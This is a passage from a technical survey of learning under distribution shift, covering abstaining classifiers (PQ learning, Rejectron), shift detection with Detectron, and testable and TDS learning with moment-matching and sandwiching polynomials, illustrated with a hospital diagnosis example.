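- If it answers "normal", it is wrong on 2 of 400 patients, or 0.5% of Q.
- If it answers "abnormal", it is wrong on almost 90% of Q.

Even the best choice has a loss of more than 20 times d/n. More unlabeled inputs from Q would not help, because they show only which patients are in the ward. In general, the first two options are about equally bad when the ward has √(8dn) patients, and each then has a loss of about √(d/(8n)).

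Wrong labels make the problem even harder. Suppose ten kinds of scan each make up 1% of P, and each hypothesis flags exactly one kind as abnormal. One of the ten is abnormal, but the training labels mark all ten as normal. The best hypothesis then disagrees with only 1% of the training labels. If Q contains the ten kinds in equal parts, with correct labels, the learner can either abstain on all ten, which is 10% of P, or answer "normal" and be wrong on 10% of Q. More generally, if some hypothesis has an error rate of at most η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that abstentions and errors add up to less than √(η/8). A version of Rejectron nearly achieves this bound.

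### The first experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters from the EMNIST data set, using a random forest and a small neural network. They trained on eight lowercase letters and used two test sets, each made up half of ordinary lowercase letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second, they imitated a spammer by taking one misclassified image of each letter and making 3,000 almost identical copies.

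The experiments used only a very simple variant of the algorithm, which trains one model to tell training images from test images and abstains on images that clearly belong to the test set. On both test sets, some threshold led to few abstentions on ordinary letters and few errors on the rest.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that does not use test inputs to decide where to abstain. It did well on the set with capitals, abstaining on 46% of the images and misclassifying 0.8% of the rest. On the set with copies, its reported error rate was 76.8%, which probably refers to the copies alone. SelectiveNet answered 76% of the images, and only half of the set were copies, so wrong answers on copies could make up at most two thirds of its answers.

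### A fixed cost for abstaining

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's model, in which an error incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention incurs a loss of c. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution".) The learner only has to keep the average loss on the test inputs low, so abstentions on P no longer matter.

The learner first trains h as usual. For any choice of test inputs to abstain on, it can then calculate the worst-case loss, which is the highest average loss under any hypothesis that fits the training data. It picks the choice with the lowest worst-case loss. The calculation uses only the training data and the test inputs, which the learner already has.

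To see why this works, suppose an opponent has replaced 10% of an ordinary test set. If the hospital knew which inputs were fake, it could abstain on those, for an average loss of 0.1c, and answer the rest. Any hypothesis that fits the training data disagrees with h on only about d/n of the rest, so the worst-case loss would be about 0.1c + d/n. The learner minimizes the worst-case loss, so it can guarantee a loss at least as low without knowing which inputs are fake.

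The same reasoning applies to a shift from P to Q, with the statistical distance in place of the 10%. The expected cost is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.4, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.046. If no input is more than k times as common under Q as under P, another bound is k times the second term. In the example with hard scans, k is 5, so this second bound is 0.030.

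The d/n rate doesn't contradict the ward example. With c = 0.1, answering "normal" for the unseen patients has an average cost of 0.005, far less than abstaining on them would, so the learner answers. A PQ learner is also a fixed-cost learner, but with √(d/n) as the second term. Conversely, Kalai and Kanade get a PQ learner with the √(d/n) rate by running their method on a test set made up mostly of inputs from P.

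The bound applies to the expected cost. A bound that holds with high probability needs an extra term of order c/√n, because the number of test inputs that fall outside P varies by chance.

### Why PQ learning can be computationally hard

For classification, both algorithms rely on a procedure that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any given data set. Usually no hypothesis fits the data sets with flipped labels perfectly, so the procedure amounts to agnostic learning, which is computationally hard even for some very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves that PQ learning requires something weaker, reliable agnostic learning.

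In this model the labels can be arbitrary, but one kind of error is much worse than the other. A positive reliable learner must output a hypothesis with a false positive rate of at most ε. The hypothesis's false negative rate may exceed, by at most ε, the lowest rate among hypotheses in the class that have no false positives. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels swapped. A class is reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds.

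Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, turns such learners into a PQ learner. It trains a classifier on P and then handles the inputs the classifier labels "normal" separately from those it labels "abnormal". For the "normal" part, it builds a data set in which half the inputs come from P with their true labels and half come from Q, all with the label "abnormal".

The true function has no false positives on this data set, and the inputs from Q that it flags are exactly those the classifier gets wrong. A positive reliable learner must therefore flag nearly as many inputs from Q as the true function does, while flagging few normal inputs from P. The algorithm abstains on the inputs the learner flags and repeats this with the remaining inputs from Q. Once the learner flags few of the remaining inputs, the classifier can be wrong on only a small number of them.

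A PQ learner can also be turned into a positive reliable learner. The negative examples in a data set serve as its training data, and the positive examples, without their labels, serve as its test inputs. The new classifier labels an input positive whenever the PQ learner's classifier abstains or answers "positive". It has few false positives if the PQ learner's classifier rarely abstains on P and makes few errors there. The learner can ensure few errors on P by mixing some negative examples into the test inputs. The new classifier also misses few of the positives that the best hypothesis without false positives would catch, because the PQ learner's classifier makes few errors on Q.

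This equivalence suggests that PQ learning is hard even for conjunctions, which are rules like "fever and cough and no rash". Finding a conjunction that fits noise-free data is easy, but a reliable learner for conjunctions could be used to learn disjunctive normal form (DNF) rules, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache)". If a DNF rule has s conjunctions, none of them has false positives, and at least one catches at least 1/s of the positives. The reliable learner would find a hypothesis nearly as good, and a standard method called boosting could combine many such hypotheses into an accurate one. In 1984, Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF rules efficiently, and Kalai and Kanade describe it as still open. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions is therefore unlikely, but they don't prove it impossible.

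For parity functions, by contrast, PQ learning is easy. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. The training labels determine the label of every input that is a sum of training inputs, added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The learner labels those inputs and abstains on all others, so it never makes an error, whatever Q is. With b bits, at most b of any n + 1 inputs are not sums of the others. If the n training inputs and a new input from P are exchangeable, the learner therefore abstains on the new input with probability at most b/(n + 1). With noisy labels, no efficient algorithm for learning parities is known, and some cryptographic systems depend on the problem being hard.

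These results concern learners that must work for every training distribution P. Efficient PQ algorithms exist for some fixed choices of P, and a later section describes them.

### A guarantee for each prediction

A PQ guarantee limits the share of wrong answers, but a patient cannot tell whether her own answer is wrong. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues give every answer a number called the reliability radius. If the radius is η, the answer is guaranteed to be correct as long as the true function is in the class and nobody has changed the input by η or more.

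In the protein test, suppose the highest normal reading in the training data is 0.48 and the lowest abnormal one is 0.70. The learner answers "abnormal" for a new reading of 0.90, with a radius of 0.20. If someone has altered that reading by less than 0.20, the original was above 0.70, so the answer is still correct. The learner abstains on a reading of 0.60. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can give a larger radius for any input.

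If nobody alters the inputs, this is the zero-error learner from the section on selective classifiers, and its answers are correct for any Q, even one that doesn't overlap the training distribution. For example, a hospital with training readings between 0.3 and 0.8 could classify patients whose readings are all above 0.9. The statistical distance is then 1, so the PQ bound on abstentions is useless, but the learner still answers every time.

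Q affects the answer rate, which Balcan and colleagues bound using the P→Q disagreement coefficient, Θ. For each r ≥ ε, some share of Q consists of inputs on which at least two hypotheses disagree, counting only hypotheses that differ from the true function on at most a share r of P. Θ is the largest ratio of that share of Q to r. If the number of training examples is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the average answer rate on Q is at least 1 − Θε − δ.

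For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, with a true cutoff of 0.62. The cutoffs within r of 0.62 disagree on an interval of width 2r, so Θ is 2 if Q equals P and 20 if Q is uniform between 0.57 and 0.67. With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner answers at least 97% of inputs in the first case and at least 79% in the second.

For intervals the bound is useless when almost nobody has the disease, because the hypotheses close to the true function then disagree everywhere.

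For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues compute the radius by solving an optimization problem. How to do this efficiently for neural networks is an open question.

### From abstaining to detecting a shift

Rejectron is also hard to use with neural networks. Even without a shift, a large network can often fit the training data and still disagree with h on many test inputs, and Rejectron has no safeguard against this overfitting. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) addresses this by measuring how much disagreement occurs without a shift.

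The Detectron method trains new models to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on a batch of new inputs. It then does the same with a batch of unused inputs from P. If the disagreement rate is significantly higher on the new batch than on the batch from P, the test reports a harmful shift, meaning that the deployed model may no longer generalize to the new inputs. For example, an image classifier that handles shifted or rotated pictures well should not trigger an alarm when it receives them.

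Detectron also avoids copying the training set n + 1 times. It gives each disagreement on the m new inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1), so that all the disagreements together count for less than one training example. It works with more than two classes as well.

Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron outperformed earlier tests on image and tabular data, with both neural networks and boosted decision trees. Its advantage was greatest for small batches, some with only ten inputs. An established test based on the classifier's output probabilities had needed about 200 inputs to detect several artificial shifts with confidence.

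Their theorem applies to a simpler procedure that trains a model on one part of the batch and counts disagreements on the rest. If there is no shift, the probability that the model disagrees more often on ten unused inputs from Q than on ten from P is at most 41%, so a higher probability implies a shift. The bound is below one half because ties are possible. The theorem does not cover Detectron itself, which trains and counts on the same inputs because splitting a batch of ten would leave too few. Detectron also tests the batch as a whole, so a hospital would learn that its model may have become unreliable but not which scans to send to a doctor.

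## What does testable learning check before it trusts the data?

Testable learning checks the training data to determine whether a fast agnostic learner can be trusted on them, whereas Detectron compares a batch of new inputs with the training data.

Suppose the hospital measures ten proteins for each patient instead of one. A linear classifier multiplies each level by a weight, adds up the results and flags the patient if the total reaches a cutoff. The inputs it flags form a halfspace, and theorists also call the classifier a halfspace. An agnostic learner aims for an error rate of at most opt + ε, where opt is the error rate of the best halfspace.

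In a standard Gaussian distribution, the measurements are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For such data, a known algorithm reaches this goal in d^Õ(1/ε²) steps, where d is now the number of measurements and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε, this is polynomial in d. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan note that, without any assumption about the inputs, decades of research have produced no agnostic algorithm for halfspaces that avoids exponential time in d. The fast algorithm will output a classifier for any data, but its proof applies only if the data are Gaussian.

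### Why a sample cannot verify the assumption

The hospital can't simply test whether its data are Gaussian, even with a single measurement per patient. The counterexample in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) is a distribution that picks at random from a very long fixed list of values, say 100 million, drawn from a Gaussian. Its statistical distance from the Gaussian is 1, the largest possible, because a Gaussian variable has zero probability of equaling any value on the list. But 1,000 draws from the list have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, and without a repeat they look exactly like 1,000 draws from the Gaussian. A larger sample doesn't help, because the list could be longer too.

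If the inputs are yes-or-no symptoms, the matching assumption is that all combinations are equally likely. This can be tested, but Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that the test needs on the order of 2^(d/2) samples for d symptoms, which is about a billion patients for 60 symptoms.

Held-out data also can't show whether the learned classifier is close to the best halfspace. If it gets 25% of held-out patients wrong, the data might be Gaussian and every halfspace about that bad, or the data might not be Gaussian and the algorithm might have missed a halfspace that is almost perfect.

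### What the tester has to guarantee

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's definition asks for less than a test of Gaussianity. It fixes a hypothesis class and a target distribution, such as halfspaces and the standard Gaussian, and requires two things of a tester-learner pair:

- **Soundness:** For every distribution of labeled examples that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error rate is at most opt + ε with high probability.
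- **Completeness:** If the inputs follow the target distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

Running the tester repeatedly can bring both probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as needed. Neither condition restricts the labels.

Soundness allows the tester to accept data that are far from Gaussian, as long as the learner succeeds on them. For example, the tester will almost certainly accept a sample from the list of 100 million values, which does no harm if the learner finds a nearly optimal halfspace there. Completeness is needed because a tester that rejected everything would be sound.

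### Comparing moments

The algorithm that works for Gaussian data is polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the labels and turns it into a classifier. Gollakota and colleagues add a simple test. For a chosen degree k, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the sample average of every product of at most k measurements, such as x₁²x₃ or x₁²x₂⁴.
2. Reject the data if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small slack. The Gaussian values of these two products are 0 and 3.
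3. Otherwise, find the polynomial p of degree k with the lowest average distance |p(x) − y| from the labels y, which are 0 or 1.
4. Find the cutoff for p that gives the fewest errors on the sample, and flag a patient when p(x) is above it.

With ten measurements and k = 4, the tester compares exactly 1,000 averages. It doesn't look at the labels.

To see why the regression works, let f be the best halfspace, and suppose that some polynomial of degree k differs from f by at most γ on average over the sample. Since f differs from the label by 1 where it is wrong and 0 elsewhere, its average distance from the labels is opt. The polynomial's average distance from the labels is therefore at most opt + γ, and the fitted polynomial p is at least as close. A cutoff drawn at random between 0 and 1 misclassifies x with probability at most |p(x) − y|, so its expected error rate is at most opt + γ, and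 the best cutoff does at least as well. With enough examples, the error rate on new patients from the same distribution is nearly the same.

The argument needs a polynomial close to f on the hospital's data, and matching moments don't guarantee one. Halfspaces have good polynomial approximations under the Gaussian. But the distance |p(x) − f(x)| is not a polynomial, so the moments the tester compared don't determine its average. That average could be small for Gaussian data and large for other data with the same moments.

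Sandwiching polynomials solve this problem. These are two polynomials of degree k, p_low and p_up, with p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x. The gap between them, p_up − p_low, is a polynomial, so its average is a fixed combination of moments. If the average gap is γ under the Gaussian and each moment of the data is within Δ of its Gaussian value, the average gap on the data is at most

γ + Δ · (sum of the absolute values of the gap's coefficients).

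Since f lies between the two polynomials, p_up differs from f by at most the gap. So if Δ is small enough, p_up approximates f well on any data that pass the test, and the regression succeeds, which proves soundness. Completeness holds because the moments of a Gaussian sample are close to their true values once the sample has roughly d^k examples or more.

Gollakota and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose each hypothesis flags nearly the same share of inputs under the target distribution as under any distribution whose moments up to degree k nearly match the target's. Then every hypothesis has sandwiching polynomials of degree k with suitably small coefficients.

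### Two samples in one dimension

For one-dimensional data, a tester can distinguish a Laplace distribution from a Gaussian by its fourth moment. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. When both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, their first three moments are the same, but the fourth is 6 for the Laplace and 3 for the Gaussian. With 10,000 readings, the sample fourth moment has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for Gaussian data and 0.5 for Laplace data. A degree-4 tester that allows a deviation of 0.5 from the Gaussian moments will therefore almost always accept the Gaussian data and reject the Laplace data.

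This rejection doesn't show that learning would have failed, since a threshold on a single measurement is easy to learn under any distribution. The tester only has to accept Gaussian data, and it may reject other data on which the learner would have done well.

The second distribution takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. It looks nothing like a bell curve, but its odd moments are 0, its second moment is 3 · 1/3 = 1 and its fourth is 9 · 1/3 = 3, the same as the Gaussian's. A large sample from it therefore passes a degree-5 test. A degree-6 test would reject it, because its sixth moment is 9 and the Gaussian's is 15.

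Whether passing the degree-5 test guarantees anything depends on the hypothesis. The polynomials 0 and x⁴/81 sandwich a rule that flags readings of 3 or more. The average gap between them is 3/81, or about 3.7%, for any data with a fourth moment of 3, including this three-point distribution.

A rule that flags readings of 0 or more is much harder to sandwich. The upper polynomial must be at least 1 at 0 and √3 and at least 0 at −√3, so its average under the three-point distribution is at least 5/6. The lower polynomial can't be positive at any negative reading, so by continuity it can't be positive at 0. It is also at most 1 at √3, so its average is at most 1/6. If both polynomials have degree 5 or less, their averages are the same under the Gaussian, so the average gap is at least 2/3 under both distributions and the theorem gives no useful bound for this rule.

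The learner still does well on these data because a quadratic polynomial can fit any labeling of their three points. But the theorem must hold for all data that pass the test.

Higher degrees narrow the gap only slowly. For every odd N, some distribution on N points matches the Gaussian's first 2N − 1 moments, and its weight at 0 shrinks only like 1/√N. By the same argument, no sandwich of degree below 300 has an average gap of 10% or less for a cutoff at 0. With ten measurements, a degree-300 test would compare about 2 × 10¹⁸ averages. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that a gap of ε for halfspaces requires a degree of order 1/ε². This degree determines the exponent in the running time, so the algorithm is practical only for large ε, even though its running time is polynomial in d.

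### How many examples testing requires

Setting computing time aside, Gollakota and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for testable learning depends on the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class can fit random labels. Draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from the target distribution and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. If the hypotheses f also output +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity is

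R_m = E[ max_f |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m)) / m| ],

where E is the average over the inputs and coin flips. A value of 1 means that the class can fit every labeling, up to swapping the two labels. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a best hypothesis that agrees or disagrees with about 60% of the coin flips.

If R_m ≤ ε/5, then m + O(1/ε²) examples are enough for testable learning. The tester computes the same quantity for the actual inputs, which requires no labels, and rejects if it is above ε/4. If the tester accepts, every hypothesis has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on the population, a property called uniform convergence. The learner can then pick the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample.

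For halfspaces, R_m becomes small under every distribution once m is large compared with d, so a tester with unlimited computing time would have no reason to reject any data. A distributional assumption is necessary only because of the time it takes to find the best halfspace.

Some other classes require too many examples. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if R_M ≥ 5ε, testable learning requires at least on the order of √M examples. The proof again uses a long list, say ten billion inputs drawn from the target, each with a coin-flip label. A sample of 1,000 from this list almost never contains a repeat, so it looks like data from the target and the tester has to accept it. The learner has seen almost none of the list's labels, so its error rate on the list is about 50%. But because R_M is large, some hypothesis fits the whole list noticeably better than that, so the learner's output violates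 soundness.

Convex sets are an extreme case. In high dimensions, random Gaussian points tend to lie near the surface of a large sphere, so a convex set can contain any chosen points from a list of them and leave out the rest, even when the list's length is exponential in the dimension d. Testable learning of convex sets therefore requires exponentially many examples. Ordinary agnostic learning needs far fewer, because its guarantee doesn't have to cover data drawn from such an artificial list.

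### What testability costs in running time

The table compares the time for ordinary agnostic learning, which relies on an assumption about the inputs without checking it, with the time for testable learning. If a diagnosis is a monotone function of yes-or-no symptoms, gaining a symptom never changes it from "ill" to "healthy".

| Hypothesis class | Assumed inputs | Ordinary agnostic learning | Testable learning |
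|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | at least 2^Ω(d) |
| Monotone functions | uniform symptoms | 2^Õ(√d/ε²) | at least 2^Ω(d) |

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved the two lower bounds and gave the first tester-learner pair for halfspaces, with a running time of d^Õ(1/ε⁴). Gollakota and colleagues improved the exponent to 1/ε², which matches the ordinary algorithm. Much faster algorithms probably don't exist even without testing, because *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) cites evidence that every agnostic learner for halfspaces under the Gaussian needs d^Ω(1/ε²) time.

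*Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) studies rules that flag an input when a polynomial of fixed degree is positive. Like halfspaces and unlike convex sets, these rules are efficiently testable for a constant ε.

Some rules combine k halfspaces, for example by flagging a patient when at least two of three linear scores are high. Until recently, the known sandwiching degree for such rules grew exponentially with k. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, reduced the degree to about k⁵, or k³ if the rule flags a patient only when all k halfspaces do. They replace the jump at the rule's boundary with a steep slope, placed outside the boundary for the upper function and inside it for the lower one. They then approximate each sloped function by a polynomial within a large ball. To keep the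 upper polynomial above the rule outside the ball, they add a second polynomial that is tiny near the center and grows quickly farther out. They build the lower polynomial symmetrically.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) derives testable learning results from bounds of this kind. Including their dependence on the error τ, the degrees are about k⁵/τ⁴ and k³/τ⁴. For a single halfspace, the older bound of 1/τ² is still better.

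A learner can be much faster if its error guarantee is weaker. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) give algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Their error rate is at most a constant times opt, plus ε. If the constant were 3 and the best halfspace erred on 5% of patients, the learner could err on slightly more than 15%. The second algorithm's tests depend on the labels as well as the inputs. For halfspaces with any boundary, *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives the first polynomial-time method with an error bound that does not grow with d.

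Assumptions about the labels can also help. Under Massart noise, each label is wrong with a probability that may depend on the patient but never exceeds a fixed limit, usually less than 1/2. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* reaches opt + ε in polynomial time under this assumption, but the hospital has to trust the assumption unless it can test it too. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that such a test is possible when the noise rate stays clearly below 1/2 and likely to be very slow when it can reach 1/2. If the rate is 1/2 for every patient, each label is a coin flip, so all classifiers are equally bad and an ordinary learner can output any of them. A tester-learner pair must also rule out labels that look like coin flips but follow some halfspace part of the time. In the known hard cases, this is as hard as agnostic learning.

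### Whether asking for labels helps

The learners so far receive a fixed set of labeled examples. In some settings, a learner can also make up an input and ask for its label, which is called a membership query. Queries can greatly speed up ordinary agnostic learning. For example, a learner with queries can learn small decision trees over uniform symptoms in polynomial time, while the known methods without queries take more than polynomial time.

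*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that membership queries largely lose their advantage in testable learning. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, then some ordinary agnostic learner without queries runs in time polynomial in t. The proof uses the task of deciding whether the labels in a data set follow some hypothesis in the class or are coin flips. In a simple version, we choose a random function r, answer all the learner's queries with r, and give the learner only the examples whose labels agree with r.

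If the original labels are coin flips, the remaining inputs still follow the target distribution, so the tester must accept, and the learner can't predict the labels of fresh examples. If the labels follow a hypothesis, that hypothesis fits all the remaining examples, so either the tester must reject or the learner must predict well. We can therefore use the outcome to distinguish the two cases without anyone answering a real query. Earlier work had shown how to turn a method for distinguishing them into an agnostic learner.

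Queries still help when the hospital wants a halfspace, with one weight per protein, because polynomial regression outputs a polynomial with a cutoff instead. Bun and colleagues use queries to output a halfspace with error at most opt + ε, in time d^O(1/ε²) plus a term that depends only on ε. Without queries, their method's guarantee weakens to 3 · opt + ε.

Every testable learner, whether or not it uses moments, also provides a test of whether any hypothesis in its class can tell the data from the target distribution. Suppose we mix the hospital's patients, all labeled 1, with an equal number of artificial Gaussian patients, all labeled 0. If some halfspace flags 30% of the real patients and 10% of the artificial ones, its error rate on the mixture is 40%. A testable learner with a small ε must then either reject the mixture or find a classifier with an error rate close to 40% or lower.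 If the real patients are Gaussian, however, no classifier can have an error rate below 50% on new examples.

### What acceptance tells the user

Suppose the tester accepts, ε is 1 percentage point and the classifier gets 25% of held-out patients wrong. Apart from sampling error, the hospital then knows that every halfspace has an error rate of at least 24%. It should therefore measure something else about its patients or use a richer hypothesis class instead of looking for a better halfspace. The hospital can estimate the 25% error rate from held-out patients without the tester, whatever the distribution.

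Testable learning guarantees an average error relative to the best hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether any particular patient's predicted label is right. If the recorded labels are almost random, the tester can accept the data and the learner can meet its guarantee with a 49% error rate. A selective classifier with a bound on its selective risk would have to abstain on most of these patients, if not all, and a conformal predictor would return many sets containing both labels. A testable learner labels every patient once the data pass, and its guarantee covers only new patients from the same distribution as the training data.

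The test can also reject data over small deviations. If 1% of otherwise Gaussian readings equal 5, the fourth moment rises from 3 to about 9, and the tester rejects the whole data set. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester discards extreme values before it computes the moments, if they are rare, but a reading of 5 is not extreme enough to be discarded.

Some methods do not require a single known target distribution. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) gives a test that accepts every distribution in a broad family. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) gives a testable learner for sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. In tolerant testable learning, the tester must also accept every distribution within a small statistical distance of the target. Klivans and colleagues note that low-degree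 sandwiching polynomials are also enough for tolerant testable learning, so the hospital could keep its data set despite the 1% of unusual readings.

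## How is abstaining on single inputs related to rejecting a whole test set?

A testable learner's guarantee for its classifier covers only new patients from the same distribution as the training data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced TDS learning to cover patients from a different distribution.

A TDS learner receives labeled inputs from P and unlabeled inputs from Q. It either rejects Q or accepts it and outputs a classifier that labels every input. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

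- **Soundness:** If the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** If P and Q have the same distribution of inputs, the learner accepts.

The learner may assume something about P, such as that it is Gaussian, but it assumes nothing about which inputs Q produces. If no hypothesis fits both populations perfectly, the permitted error rises to ε plus a constant times λ, where λ is again the lowest combined error of any hypothesis on P and Q. Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS learner can avoid an error of order λ.

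In ordinary testable learning, the realizable case is trivial because the hospital can measure its classifier's error rate on held-out patients. Under a shift, it has no labels from the new population, so it can't measure the error rate there. TDS learning can therefore be much slower than ordinary learning, even when the labels are perfect. For convex sets under a Gaussian P and a fixed ε, a known algorithm for ordinary learning takes 2^Õ(√d) steps, where d is the number of measurements, while every TDS learner needs 2^Ω(d) steps.

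This is again because a convex set can pick out any subset of a long list of Gaussian points. Suppose Q draws from such a list, coin flips choose some of its points, and the true set is the smallest convex set containing the chosen points. That set contains almost no other Gaussian points, so almost every training label is "outside". The learner has to accept Q because Q looks Gaussian, but its classifier is wrong on about half of Q.

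### How a selective classifier yields a test

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when there is no shift between P and Q. The general algorithm of Klivans and colleagues compares the moments of a sample from Q with those of P, so a few unusual inputs can make it reject all of Q, as in ordinary testable learning. A tolerant TDS learner must accept whenever the statistical distance between P and Q is at most some tolerance θ.

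Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient tolerant learners. They also adapted an argument by Klivans and colleagues that turns any PQ learner into a tolerant TDS learner. Suppose the PQ learner outputs a classifier h and a selection function g, where g abstains on at most a share η of P, and the inputs that h answers wrongly make up at most a share γ of Q. The hospital then does the following:

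1. It applies g to a fresh unlabeled sample from Q and measures how often g abstains.
2. If the abstention rate exceeds η + θ by more than a small margin for sampling error, it rejects Q.
3. Otherwise it accepts Q and uses h on every input, without g.

If the distance between P and Q is at most θ, then g abstains on at most η + θ of Q, by the inequality that bounded abstentions for PQ learners. The hospital therefore accepts, which proves completeness. For soundness, h can be wrong on an input from Q in two ways. Either g abstains on that input, or g answers it and the answer is wrong. After acceptance, the first kind makes up at most η + θ + ε of Q and the second at most γ, so the error rate is at most

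γ + η + θ + ε.

With η, γ and ε at 1% and θ at 5%, this is 8%. Suppose 30 of 1,000 new scans come from an unfamiliar machine, and g abstains on those and on ten others. The abstention rate is 4%, so the hospital accepts. If 200 scans came from that machine and g abstained on all of them, the hospital would reject the whole batch.

The bound counts every abstention as an error, so it is often pessimistic. The decision depends on the abstention rate rather than on the distance. If all the new patients come from one small part of the old population, the distance is large, but the hospital still accepts the test set as long as g answers there.

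A hospital that has g would usually do better to keep using it. In the first case, it could send 40 scans to a doctor instead of letting h label them. In the second, it could still use h on the other 800. The construction is more useful for comparing how hard the two problems are. An efficient PQ learner yields an efficient TDS learner, so the 2^Ω(d) lower bound for TDS learning of convex sets also applies to PQ learning, and the PQ learner for parity functions gives an efficient TDS learner for them.

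### Why a test does not yield a selective classifier

Like Detectron, a TDS learner accepts or rejects a batch of 1,000 scans only as a whole. After a rejection, the hospital could delete scans until the learner accepts the rest, but there are 2^1000 subsets to try. The hospital also needs a rule that abstains on few inputs from P and works on fresh scans. Goel and colleagues note that it is unclear how to prune a data set efficiently so that its moments match those of P. Even successful pruning might remove a constant fraction of the ordinary inputs.

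Sometimes abstaining on a few readings cannot bring the share that a classifier flags under Q close to the share it flags under P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and the classifier flags every reading of 0 or more, which is half of P and all of Q. Suppose a selection function may abstain on at most 1% of P. It can then abstain on at most 2% of Q, because Q's density is never more than twice P's. It must therefore answer at least 98% of Q, and the classifier flags all of those readings.

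Yet there is no reason to abstain here. Since no reading is more than twice as common under Q as under P, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most twice its error rate on P. A PQ learner therefore needs a condition that allows Q to concentrate on one part of P.

Noisy labels also prevent a general conversion from TDS learning to PQ learning from preserving the error bound. A TDS learner can achieve an error of order λ, but for some classes a PQ learner's abstentions and errors add up to at least the order of √λ. For those classes, converting a PQ learner into a TDS learner gives a worse error bound on noisy data than a TDS learner can achieve directly.

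### Squared gaps and average gaps

The general TDS learner of Klivans and colleagues runs a moment test and also fits a polynomial p to the training labels, using the sign of p to classify. The proof must show that p is close to the true function f on Q, even though the learner fitted p on P.

In the previous section, sandwiching polynomials p_low and p_up with a small average gap were enough. The labeled data were the same data that had passed the test, so the regression could find a polynomial that fit them. Here the labels come from P, and the distance |p − p_low| is not a polynomial, so matching moments don't keep its average the same on Q. The square of the distance is a polynomial, though. Since f lies between p_low and p_up,

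E_Q[(p − f)²] ≤ 2 · E_Q[(p − p_low)²] + 2 · E_Q[(p_up − p_low)²].

If the three polynomials have degree at most k and the moments of P and Q match up to degree 2k, both terms on the right are about the same under Q as under P. Under P, the first term is small when the best hypothesis makes few errors, because p and p_low are then both close to the labels, and the second is small when the sandwich has a small average squared gap. This condition on the squared gap is called L2 sandwiching, while L1 sandwiching requires a small average gap.

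L2 sandwiching can be much harder, because squaring magnifies rare large gaps. For the rule that flags readings of 3 or more, the earlier sandwich of 0 and x⁴/81 has an average gap of 3.7% under a standard Gaussian and an average squared gap of 1.6%. Replacing the upper polynomial with x¹⁰/3¹⁰ lowers the average gap to 1.6% but raises the average squared gap to 19%, because x¹⁰ is very large at rare extreme readings.

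Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues proved in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) that L1 sandwiching is enough for TDS learning. Their learner trains a classifier f̂ on P, then compares the moments of P and Q separately for the inputs that f̂ flags and those it doesn't. It does this by computing averages of products such as f̂(x) · x₁²x₃, in which unflagged inputs count as zero. These averages are called the Chow parameters of f̂, after C. K. Chow's work on threshold functions.

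The proof needs no squares. The classifier f̂ and the true function f disagree on x if f̂ is 1 and f is 0, or the reverse. Written as a formula, the disagreement at x is

f̂ · (1 − f) + (1 − f̂) · f ≤ f̂ · (1 − p_low) + (1 − f̂) · p_up.

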